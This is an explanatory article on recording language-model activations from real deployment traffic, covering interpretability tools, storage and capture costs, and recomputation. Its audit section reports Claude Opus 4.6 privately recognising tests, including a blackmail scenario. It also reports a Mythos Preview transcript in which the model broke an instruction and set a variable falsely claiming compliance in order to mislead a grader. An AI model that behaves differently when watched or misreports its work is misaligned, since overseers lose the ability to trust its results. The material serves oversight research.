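# Cost and privacy limits on retaining internal activations from deployment traffic

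## What are activations, and why keep those from real conversations?

A language model is a program that continues a text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. An activation is one of these lists, called a vector, that the model computes for one small piece of text at one point in its network. A short conversation produces hundreds of millions of these numbers, and the computers that run the model normally overwrite them within moments. Interpretability researchers study how such models work inside. They have found internal mechanisms in the laboratory, mostly with prompts they wrote themselves, and they need to keep some activations from real conversations to learn whether the same mechanisms operate when ordinary people use the model.

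### Inside the model

Software first splits a text into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 entries, according to its documentation page, *Kimi K2 Base*. The model looks up a starting vector for each token. The length of that vector is the model's width.

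The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + update(ℓ),

where the update depends on h(ℓ−1) and on the vectors of the tokens before it. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. It is the usual place to record activations, because each layer's contribution ends up in it. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks the next token from those probabilities.

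The system processes a conversation in two phases. In prefill, it runs all of the user's text through the model's layers in parallel. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, with a separate pass through every layer for each token. Both phases produce a vector for every token at every layer, so the user's text and the model's reply yield the same kind of data.

During decode, the attention step needs two more vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. It compares the current token with the keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then takes the weighted sum of the values. Recomputing every key and value for each new token would waste a lot of computation, so the system keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. It frees that memory when other users need it. Most interpretability tools also take the residual stream as input rather than keys and values.

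Serving software offers little support for capturing the residual stream itself. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that serving systems reuse memory aggressively and expose only a few internal quantities, often through debugging tools. Their capture library slowed moderate online serving by about 6% on average, so the lack of support is partly a matter of engineering habit.

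### Turning vectors into something readable

People can't interpret a raw activation by reading it. The simplest tool for interpreting one is a probe, a small classifier that outputs a score for a single property. The most common kind computes the score as w·h + b, which means it multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as conversations that people have marked as high-stakes or harmless. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it detects only the property it was trained to detect.

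A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more general. It is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with nearly all the weights at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to concepts a person can recognise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, before it called the calculator. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

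The natural language autoencoder in the paper's title uses text instead of the dictionary. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one of them truncated. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original closely, and the finished versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the original vectors. The descriptions are easy to read but partly wrong. For example, one description for a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

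### Interventional and observational evidence

Researchers can use tools like these to gather two kinds of evidence about a mechanism. They get interventional evidence by changing activations and observing what the model does, and observational evidence by recording activations while the model runs normally.

One intervention experiment used rhyme. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote that description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the residual stream at that token. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This is good evidence that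 the representation influences the output, although the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

An experiment that adds a vector to a model's activations can show that a mechanism is able to drive behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The vector may put the model into a state that no user's message would, and a mechanism that works in the laboratory may be inactive in real conversations. Recordings from those conversations can show whether and how often the mechanism occurs, but a pattern that accompanies a behaviour need not cause it. A claim that a mechanism matters in practice therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

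Those recordings have to come from natural rollouts, which are conversations or agent runs (tasks in which the model takes a series of actions with tools) that arose in ordinary use and that no researcher wrote or altered. This is partly because test prompts are tidier than real ones and cover only the situations their writers thought of. A model may also identify a test as a test and process it differently from ordinary use.

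### What an audit found

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its researchers audited the model and used natural language autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. The usual check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition the model does not write down.

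One of the tests checks whether the model will resort to blackmail. In a simulated company, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning showed no suspicion, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

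Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked beyond single transcripts to sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each token. An automated grader marked a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

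For comparison, the researchers needed conversations that were not tests, so they used internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and traffic from users who had opted in to training. The grader flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took that 4% as a rough noise floor and found measured awareness above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's output never expressed suspicion.

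The noise floor is imprecise. A result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so measured awareness barely above 5% is weak evidence. What the model actually registered can't be observed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changes when it should. On six evaluations they added a vector for "this is a test" to the residual stream, or subtracted it, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly each time. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a chatty message from someone who had just run the sample in a lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

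The scores are best used for comparison, since a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated, probably because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand often miss the short passage where the model recognizes the test. Anyone choosing which activations to keep could miss such passages in the same way.

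Results from the rewritten prompts suggest that more realistic tests help, but judging whether a test resembles deployment requires deployment data for comparison. The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a training transcript in which the model used macros after being told not to, then set a variable declaring that it had used none. The autoencoder described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Training transcripts cannot establish whether anything similar happens when the model is working with a customer.

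Storing activations lets researchers investigate questions that nobody thought to ask when the model produced them. Reading activations as they arise, recording a score and discarding the rest works only for questions chosen in advance. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led to the discovery of faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question, posed in advance, would have revealed this.

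### Three limits and a reference deployment

Keeping activations from real conversations is difficult for three reasons. First, they are expensive to capture and store, because one residual-stream vector of a large model takes up thousands of times as many bytes as its token. Second, keeping them puts users' privacy at risk, since they carry information about what people wrote and who they are, sometimes enough to recover the text. Third, the mechanisms of most interest for safety may operate in so few conversations that a sample of manageable size contains none of them.

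These limits interact. To show how, the worked examples that follow all use the same reference deployment, an invented service with realistic dimensions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 7,168 numbers | Kimi K2 |
| Layers | 61 | Kimi K2 |
| Storage per number | 2 bytes | assumption |
| Conversations per day | 50 million | assumption |
| Tokens per conversation | 2,000 | assumption |
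| Tokens per day | 100 billion | 50 million × 2,000 |
| Rate of the mechanism | 1 conversation in 1 million | assumption |
| Conversations with the mechanism per day | 50, on average | 50 million ÷ 1 million |

The width and number of layers come from Moonshot AI's documentation, and they match the values in NVIDIA's *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*, a configuration for running the same model in NVIDIA's software. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, with 688 billion parameters, that also has this width and number of layers. Makers of the leading closed models do not generally publish such figures. The 2 bytes are a common choice for activations, but they are an assumption here because Moonshot AI documents only the format of the model's stored weights, which is more compact.

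The reference deployment's traffic is modest by the standards of the largest providers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's model APIs, the interfaces that outside software uses to call its models, processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. At that rate, they would process a full day of the reference deployment's traffic in a little over three minutes. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that by May the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, including search, which is about a thousand times the reference deployment's traffic. A real provider's storage problem could therefore be hundreds of times larger than the worked examples suggest, and it would have proportionally more rare events to study.

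The least realistic of these assumptions is that every conversation is 2,000 tokens long. Real conversations range from a single question to agent runs that fill Kimi K2's entire 128,000-token context, which is as long as 64 reference conversations. The rate of one in a million is also a placeholder, because nobody has published how often a mechanism of this kind fires in deployment. The Claude Code comparison in the Opus 4.6 audit used 50 transcripts. At the assumed rate, a random sample of 50 conversations from the reference deployment would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including any in which the mechanism fires.

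## How much data is it, and what does it cost to copy out and store?

To expect even one case of a one-in-a-million mechanism, researchers at the reference deployment would have to keep activations from a million randomly chosen conversations. A short formula gives the size of such a collection:

bytes per token = width × layers kept × bytes per number.

One layer of the reference deployment produces 7,168 × 1 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token, or 28.7 MB for a 2,000-token conversation. Keeping all 61 layers raises this to 874,496 bytes per token and 1.75 GB per conversation. Researchers sometimes also record other points, such as the output of each layer's attention step. Each of these points adds another vector per token, which counts as another layer in the formula if it has the same width.

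The text of a conversation takes up very little space compared with its activations. Software stores each token as a number that gives its position in the vocabulary. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, too few for Kimi K2's vocabulary of about 160,000, so the reference deployment uses 4 bytes per token and stores a conversation in 8 KB. One layer's activations take up 3,584 times as much space. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. It counts 2 bytes of text and 8,192 bytes of activations per token, a ratio of 4,096. With 4-byte token numbers, the ratio would be 2,048.

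| | Token numbers only | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 4 bytes | 14,336 bytes | 874,496 bytes |
| Per conversation | 8 KB | 28.7 MB | 1.75 GB |
| Per day | 0.4 TB | 1.43 PB | 87.4 PB |
| Total after 30 days | 12 TB | 43 PB | 2.6 EB |
| Storage bill per month | $220 | $0.80 million | $49 million |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and an exabyte (EB) is a thousand petabytes.

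### The storage bill

The bills in the table assume that the provider deletes each day's activations after 30 days, so after the first month it always holds 30 days of traffic. They use the list price of object storage, the standard cloud service for large collections of files. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed the standard class in its US regions at $0.000027397 per gibibyte-hour, or $0.020 per gibibyte-month. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) A sample bill from Google Cloud still used $0.020 in September 2026. Toor, the marketing chief of the storage vendor Cloudian, puts Amazon's price at $0.021 per gigabyte-month for data beyond the first 500 TB.

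Storing one layer of a single conversation's activations for a month costs about a twentieth of a cent, and storing all 61 layers costs about 3.3 cents. A million conversations, the number expected to contain one case of the mechanism, would cost about $530 a month to store at one layer and $33,000 at all layers.

Providers typically charge for their models per million tokens. Storing activations for a month costs $0.27 per million tokens for one layer's activations and $16 for every layer's. If a customer pays less than $16 per million tokens, the provider would spend more on storing every layer's activations for a month than it earned from the conversation.

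Cloud companies also charge for each write. Google Cloud's sample bill uses $0.0050 per 1,000 writes. At that rate, one file per conversation would cost the reference deployment $250 a day, which is small compared with the cost of storage. One file per token would cost $500,000 a day, so capture software has to group the vectors into larger files before writing them.

Cheaper storage classes exist, but their terms suit long-term archives. Google Cloud's archive class costs about a seventeenth as much as its standard class. Amazon's archive classes bill for at least 90 days, or 180 in the cheapest one, and most ways of reading the data back cost extra, according to AWS's pricing page, *Amazon S3*. Short retention protects users, but a provider that deleted activations after 30 days would still pay for six months of storage in that cheapest class, which removes much of the saving.

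List prices are better for comparing options than for predicting a particular company's bill, because large customers negotiate discounts and the largest AI developers run their own data centres. A discount would still leave one bill 61 times the other.

### How much researchers have stored

Several research groups have stored activations in similar quantities, and their totals agree with the formula. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2. Goodfire recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. At 14,336 bytes per token, the vectors should come to 43 TB. Compression reduced this by roughly a quarter, to about 33 TB. The reference deployment processes 3 billion tokens every 43 minutes.

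Researchers at Google DeepMind have stored far more, because they wanted autoencoders for every layer. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used the versions of Gemma 2, a family of small open models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They recorded the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in each layer. One of these points in one layer of the larger model took up about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens. (A tebibyte, or TiB, is about 10% larger than a terabyte.) The larger model's vectors contain 3,584 numbers, half as many as Kimi K2's, but the researchers stored each number in 4 bytes, so a vector takes up the same 14,336 bytes. The formula gives 104 TiB.

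All the points in both models came to about 17 PiB. Some longer runs, a larger model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB, or 22.5 PB. Half of this was probably unnecessary, because Lieberum and colleagues' own comparison found that autoencoders performed about as well with 2-byte activations as with 4-byte ones. He and colleagues cite this comparison and used 2 bytes per number. It is good evidence for the 2 bytes assumed for the reference deployment, at least when the activations are used to train or run an autoencoder.

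The next version of the project was about five times as large, with about 110 PB of stored data according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes autoencoders trained for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and tools trained to follow a feature across several layers. The reference deployment would produce 110 PB of activations in about 30 hours if it kept all layers, or in 77 days if it kept one.

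Storing one layer of all traffic for a month is therefore within the range of what a large company has already stored for research. Storing all layers for a month would take about 24 times as much space as Gemma Scope 2.

Collections of this size are also slow to read. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to train a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without stalling. At that speed, one pass through a month of the reference deployment's activations at one layer would take about 15 months. To avoid stalls, the researchers split the data among many servers and let several training jobs share each read. A provider would need a similar system before anyone could search its archive for a mechanism.

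He and colleagues avoided storing activations by generating them in small batches, training on each batch and then discarding it. This let them train an autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. They estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. Their method works only for researchers who still have the text and can run it through the model again.

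None of these groups recorded activations from a live service. Goodfire used text prepared in advance, and the Gemma researchers mostly used text similar to pretraining data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets and had the models write new replies. All of them could run the model whenever they liked and as fast as their disks could handle. A provider that records real conversations must do so while users wait for replies.

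### Why simple capture slows a model down

Developers write most language models in PyTorch, a software framework that makes it easy to record activations. A researcher attaches a hook, a piece of Python code that runs each time a chosen part of the model finishes running. Hooks are convenient for research, but they interfere with the methods that make a serving system fast.

One of these methods is the CUDA graph. To generate a token, a GPU runs a long sequence of small operations, and the CPU, the server's main processor, takes time to launch each one. The serving system therefore records the sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it for every later token with very little work from the CPU. Replay works only if the same operations use the same memory addresses each time. A hook's Python code runs on the CPU in the middle of the sequence, so the system can't replay the recording and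 has to launch the operations individually.

Hooks also tend to leave the GPU idle while they copy data. The system soon reuses GPU memory, so a simple hook copies each vector to the server's main memory before the model continues.

Yu and colleagues measured these two effects separately on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They ran prefill on 64 texts of 128 tokens each, then ten decode steps. They compared their own library, DMI-Lib, with two common methods and with a version of DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer. The table shows how much longer a step took with capture than without.

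| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Built-in output of the Hugging Face library | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The Hugging Face library leaves the fast path mostly intact but stops the model during each copy. This more than doubles the time for prefill, which produces thousands of vectors at once, but slows decode much less. DMI-Lib without its buffer slows decode more than prefill. Nearly all of its extra time comes from computation, because it loses the benefit of the CUDA graph. PyTorch hooks have both problems and roughly double the time in both phases.

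### Copying in the background

Goodfire's solution is nearly the same as that of Yu and colleagues. When the model finishes a layer, their software copies the vectors to a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory reserved in advance. This copy is very fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can continue straight away.

A separate CPU thread then moves the contents of the buffer to main memory while the GPU computes the next step. The thread uses pinned memory, which the operating system cannot relocate, so the hardware can transfer data there without help from the CPU. Another thread sorts the vectors, compresses them in Goodfire's version, and writes them to disk. DMI-Lib sends them to a database. As long as each stage keeps up on average, the buffers absorb short bursts and the user sees little delay.

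Goodfire did without CUDA graphs because it only needed prefill, where they bring little benefit. A live service also has to generate replies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their capture step as a separate GPU operation that the serving system records in the graph. Any system that captures live conversations needs something similar.

Much of the remaining work is bookkeeping. A serving system combines tokens from many users into one batch and splits long prompts over several steps, so the capture software has to record which conversation each vector belongs to and its position in the text. An error would corrupt the data for research and could also store one user's activations under another user's account.

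Running a model on several GPUs can multiply the amount of data stored. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs, each of which computed part of every layer's update. The GPUs then combined their results, so all eight had the same complete vector. Goodfire recorded the vectors at this point, so it did not have to assemble them from pieces. But software that saved the vectors from every GPU would store eight identical copies, and the reference deployment would write 11.5 PB a day for one layer instead of 1.43 PB.

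With this design, Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU server, and ten servers finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

### What capture costs a running service

Goodfire showed that the method works on a trillion-parameter model during prefill. The best evidence on live serving comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested DMI-Lib on much smaller models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They ran the main tests on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

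In the offline tests, the models processed 500 requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations, with no users waiting. Recording one vector per layer plus two sets of values at the end of the model slowed processing by 1.0 to 3.3% with DMI-Lib and by 20.0 to 42.5% with the fastest alternative. Yu and colleagues then recorded seven points in every layer, for a total of 224 to 280 depending on the model. This slowed processing by 0.4 to 6.8% with DMI-Lib and by 34.0 to 59.8% with PyTorch hooks.

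The online tests ran on vLLM, a popular open-source serving system, with requests arriving at random intervals, at average rates from 1 to 256 per second. The slowdown of about 6% under moderate load comes from these tests. DMI-Lib increased the time per generated token by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second. Existing tools slowed serving much more, even at one request per second. With a capture plug-in for vLLM, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 12 to 34 without it. The debugging output of NVIDIA's serving software roughly doubled the time per token.

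DMI-Lib also takes up GPU memory that the server could otherwise use for customers' requests. With a 2 GB buffer, an H100 running Qwen3-14B could handle 116 requests at once, compared with 124 without capture. A provider with fully loaded servers would need about 7% more GPUs to make up for this, plus more to make up for any slowdown.

Capturing activations can even change the computation being recorded. Software that optimises a model often merges neighbouring operations and keeps the intermediate result at higher precision. A capture point between those operations forces the GPU to write the result to memory in the model's usual 2-byte format, which rounds it. Yu and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The output was bit-for-bit identical at most capture points, but it changed slightly when they recorded the attention step's keys or the queries it compares with them.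 Researchers studying how a model behaves in ordinary use should check for such differences before choosing where to record.

Yu and colleagues kept the database in main memory for their main tests, so those results don't include the time spent writing to disk. They measured disk writes separately with Qwen3-4B and 640 artificial requests. The run took 384.1 seconds with no database and 402.7 seconds with a database on disk, an increase of 4.86%. With the database in memory, the increase was 1.31%.

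These percentages are encouraging, but the tests were small. The disk test processed about 400,000 tokens at roughly 1,050 per second, while the reference deployment averages 1.16 million per second, about 1,100 times as many. Each online run lasted 30 seconds, which may be too short for a slow disk to affect the results, since the buffers can hold a backlog for a while. Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.7 to 3.3% when they split a model across two and four GPUs, but they did not test a model that spans several servers.

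The overhead of copying out activations may depend less on model size than parameter counts suggest. Kimi K2 produces a little over twice as many bytes of residual stream per token as Qwen3-14B (874 KB against 410 KB at all layers). It also does only a little over twice as much arithmetic per token, because it uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each one. Both models therefore have about the same amount of time to move each byte. Overheads of a few percent are plausible at Kimi K2's size, but only a test on a large live service could confirm them.

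### The limit of the link

Background copying works only while data leaves the GPU at least as fast as the model produces it. The data travels over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. If the model keeps producing data faster than PCIe can carry it, the buffer eventually fills, and the software has to slow the model down or discard data. A larger buffer only delays this.

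To overload the link, Yu and colleagues ran a prefill-only test, since prefill is the phase that produces activations fastest. A small set of capture points stayed within the link's capacity and slowed the model by 12.9 to 31.6%. With all 325 capture points on, the model took 575 to 726% longer, so a one-minute job took about seven or eight minutes. PyTorch hooks were only slightly worse, at 807%, because more efficient software makes little difference once the link is full.

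The 325 points included attention patterns, the weights that each attention step gives to earlier tokens. A residual vector stays the same size as the conversation grows, but each new token adds an attention weight for every earlier one, so the total number of weights grows with the square of the conversation's length. Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads per layer, each with its own set of weights. For a 2,000-token conversation, the full patterns at all 61 layers would take up about 31 GB at 2 bytes per weight, 18 times as much as the residual stream. Fast attention software never writes these weights to memory, so researchers who want them also have to switch to a slower version.

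The overload result is therefore a poor guide to the cost of recording only the residual stream. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link, the type an H100 uses, can carry about 63 GB per second in each direction under ideal conditions. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, an eight-GPU server would produce 0.2 GB per second of activations from one layer and 12 GB per second from all 61. Even the larger figure is well within the capacity of one link, and the server has eight. A server that read prompts four times as fast would produce 49 GB per second from all layers. It would need to divide the copying among its GPUs, since few links reach their ideal speed.

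When the link does fill up, DMI-Lib can record fewer points or fewer conversations. In another overload test, the software left some requests out of the recording, and the slowdown fell from 692% to 55.8%. Users still received replies to the requests that weren't recorded. But that slowdown is still far too much for most commercial services, so a provider would have to leave out more requests or record fewer points.

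Dropping requests during overload also distorts the sample. One of DMI-Lib's built-in rules drops the newest requests first to complete the recordings that are nearly finished. Overload is most likely when traffic is heavy or prompts are long, so the archive would contain too few conversations from busy hours and possibly too few with long documents. If the mechanism is more common in those conversations, researchers would underestimate how often it occurs. It would be safer to choose a random share of conversations in advance, small enough for the link to handle at the busiest time of day.

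### Which cost comes first

For one layer, storage is the first serious cost. The entire reference deployment would produce 16.6 GB per second on average, which a single PCIe link could carry if all the traffic passed through one server. But keeping 43 PB would take about 1,430 hard drives of 30 TB each, before any backup copies.

The slowdown from capture also costs money, since the provider needs more GPUs to serve the same traffic. At Goodfire's speed, the average load would take about 660 GPUs. Generating text is slower than reading it, and traffic has peaks, so a realistic number might be 2,000. A 6% slowdown would require 120 more GPUs, or about 88,000 GPU-hours a month. Storage, at $0.80 million, would be the larger expense unless a GPU-hour cost more than about $9.

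With all 61 layers, storage is an even larger share of the cost. The GPU links could probably still handle the residual stream, but the storage system would have to take in about 1 TB per second continuously. It would hold 2.6 EB, enough to fill about 87,000 of the same drives, at a list price of $49 million a month. PCIe would become the first limit only if researchers also wanted attention patterns, or if a few servers handled most of the long prompts.

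Storage cost falls in proportion to the share of data recorded, so a provider can cover more conversations for the same money by keeping fewer layers of each. For $0.80 million a month, it could keep one layer of every conversation and expect to capture about 1,500 cases of the one-in-a-million mechanism over 30 days. For the same money, it could keep all 61 layers of one conversation in 61 and expect about 25 cases. Keeping a single layer captures more cases, but this helps only if researchers already know a layer where the mechanism is visible.

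## Is it cheaper to keep the text and recompute the activations later?

Keeping the text and recomputing the activations later is usually cheaper. An activation depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point, so a provider that keeps both can recompute it when a researcher needs it. For a conversation in the reference deployment, 8 KB of token IDs would replace 28.7 MB of activations per layer. The provider would pay for GPU time instead of activation storage, and only for conversations that someone wants to study.

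### How recomputation works

The provider first saves the exact sequence of tokens, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any tool outputs, the model's reply and reasoning, and the special markers between them. Saving ordinary text is not quite enough, because a model sometimes writes a word as two tokens where the software would turn the same letters into one, and different tokens produce different activations. *T1* (2026), which describes how to train agents that work in a computer terminal, avoids this problem by keeping the token numbers the model generated.

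The provider also records the model version and any settings that affect the arithmetic, such as the number format. It doesn't need the settings for picking tokens, because the rerun doesn't pick any.

To recompute the activations, a server loads the same weights and runs the whole conversation, including the reply, through prefill. This gives the same values as the original decode, apart from rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode, so rerunning a reply is cheaper than generating it. The server records the layers that researchers want and can stop after the last of them, so recording layer 20 of 61 takes about a third of the computation of a full pass.

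### The break-even point

At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, processing a billion tokens takes about 159 GPU-hours, or $397 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. One layer of activations for the same tokens is 14.3 TB and costs $267 a month to store at Google Cloud's list price. Storage becomes more expensive than one full recomputation after about 45 days. If researchers rerun only 1% of the conversations, storing all the activations becomes more expensive than recomputing after about 11 hours.

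In general, storing activations costs more than recomputing them when

L × b × p × t > f × g.

On the left, L is the number of layers stored, b is the number of bytes per token in each layer, p is the price of storing a byte for a month, and t is the number of months. On the right, g is the GPU cost of rerunning one token, and f is the average number of times researchers rerun each token. For example, f is 0.01 if they rerun 1% of the traffic once, and 3 if they rerun all of it three times. The formula omits the cost of storing the tokens, which is tiny.

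| Share of traffic rerun once | Break-even, one layer stored | Break-even, all 61 layers stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 days | 18 hours |
| 10% | 4.5 days | 1.8 hours |
| 1% | 11 hours | 11 minutes |

These times change in proportion to the assumptions. Doubling the price of a GPU-hour to $5 would double them, and running prefill four times as fast would cut the 45 days to 11.

If the reference deployment deletes activations after 30 days, storing one layer is cheaper than recomputing it only when researchers would otherwise rerun at least two thirds of the traffic. Storing all 61 layers is cheaper only when they would otherwise rerun every conversation about 40 times.

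The formula also leaves out the cost of capturing activations while users wait. Yu and colleagues measured a 6% slowdown, which would require about 120 extra GPUs in the reference deployment and add $0.07 per million tokens. Recomputing costs $0.40 per million tokens, so a provider that expects to rerun less than about 18% of its traffic would save money by recomputing, even if storage were free.

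Recomputation is less attractive for a mechanism that leaves no trace in the text, because researchers can't tell which conversations to rerun. Rerunning a random million conversations would cost about $800 and, on average, include one case. Rerunning a full day's traffic would cost about $40,000 and should include all 50 or so cases. Researchers can test many probes in the same pass, but they need another pass to answer a question they think of later.

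### Why the numbers come out slightly different

Computers store most activations with only a few significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, but if it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

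A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, which splits long sums into parts. The fastest way to split them depends on how many tokens the GPU is processing at once. Other users' requests in the same batch change that number, so the rounding in one person's conversation depends on how busy the service is.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even though the system always picked the most probable token. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Recomputing activations from stored text can't cause this branching because the tokens are already fixed, but the recomputed activations can still contain the small numerical differences that caused it.

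Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same batch always gives the same result, since the kernels in a normal pass do not depend on timing. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found an exception. On an H100 running a single request with the default attention software, four runs of one prompt produced two different replies. The replies became identical after the researchers disabled that software. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which is the smallest step the usual 2-byte format can represent at that size, but was enough for another token to overtake it.

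Recomputing decoded tokens with prefill also changes the order of the sums. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that prefilling all 150 tokens of a sequence groups the attention sums differently from prefilling 100 and then decoding the other 50. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer maths problems in a serving system and recomputed the token probabilities in standard training software. Over a training run, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the probabilities matched bit for bit.

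Activations that don't match bit for bit may differ only in the last digit. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the size of the differences, comparing last-layer activations from normal generation with those from a prefill rerun. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, 91.5% of the numbers had the same exponent in both runs. The exponent is the power of two that sets a number's approximate size. Among the 128 largest numbers in each vector, the share was 99.5%. Most of the large discrepancies were in numbers close to zero.

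Ong and colleagues also changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the attention software between generation and rerun. In the worst case, at least 100 of the 128 largest numbers still had the same exponent, and those that did differed by less than 5% on average. The differences grew moderately with reply length. They are probably smaller in the middle layers that interpretability researchers often study, because fewer layers have contributed to the error. However, the three models tested were all small, and none had Kimi K2's design.

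### When the rerun uses different experts

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the router selects. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which covers software for training language models, describes a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 originally but to experts 2 and 8 on the rerun, so the rerun may compute something quite different.

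Rerunning text through a mixture-of-experts model in different software often sends tokens to different experts. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 2,048 maths problems in a serving system, then reran the text in training software. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

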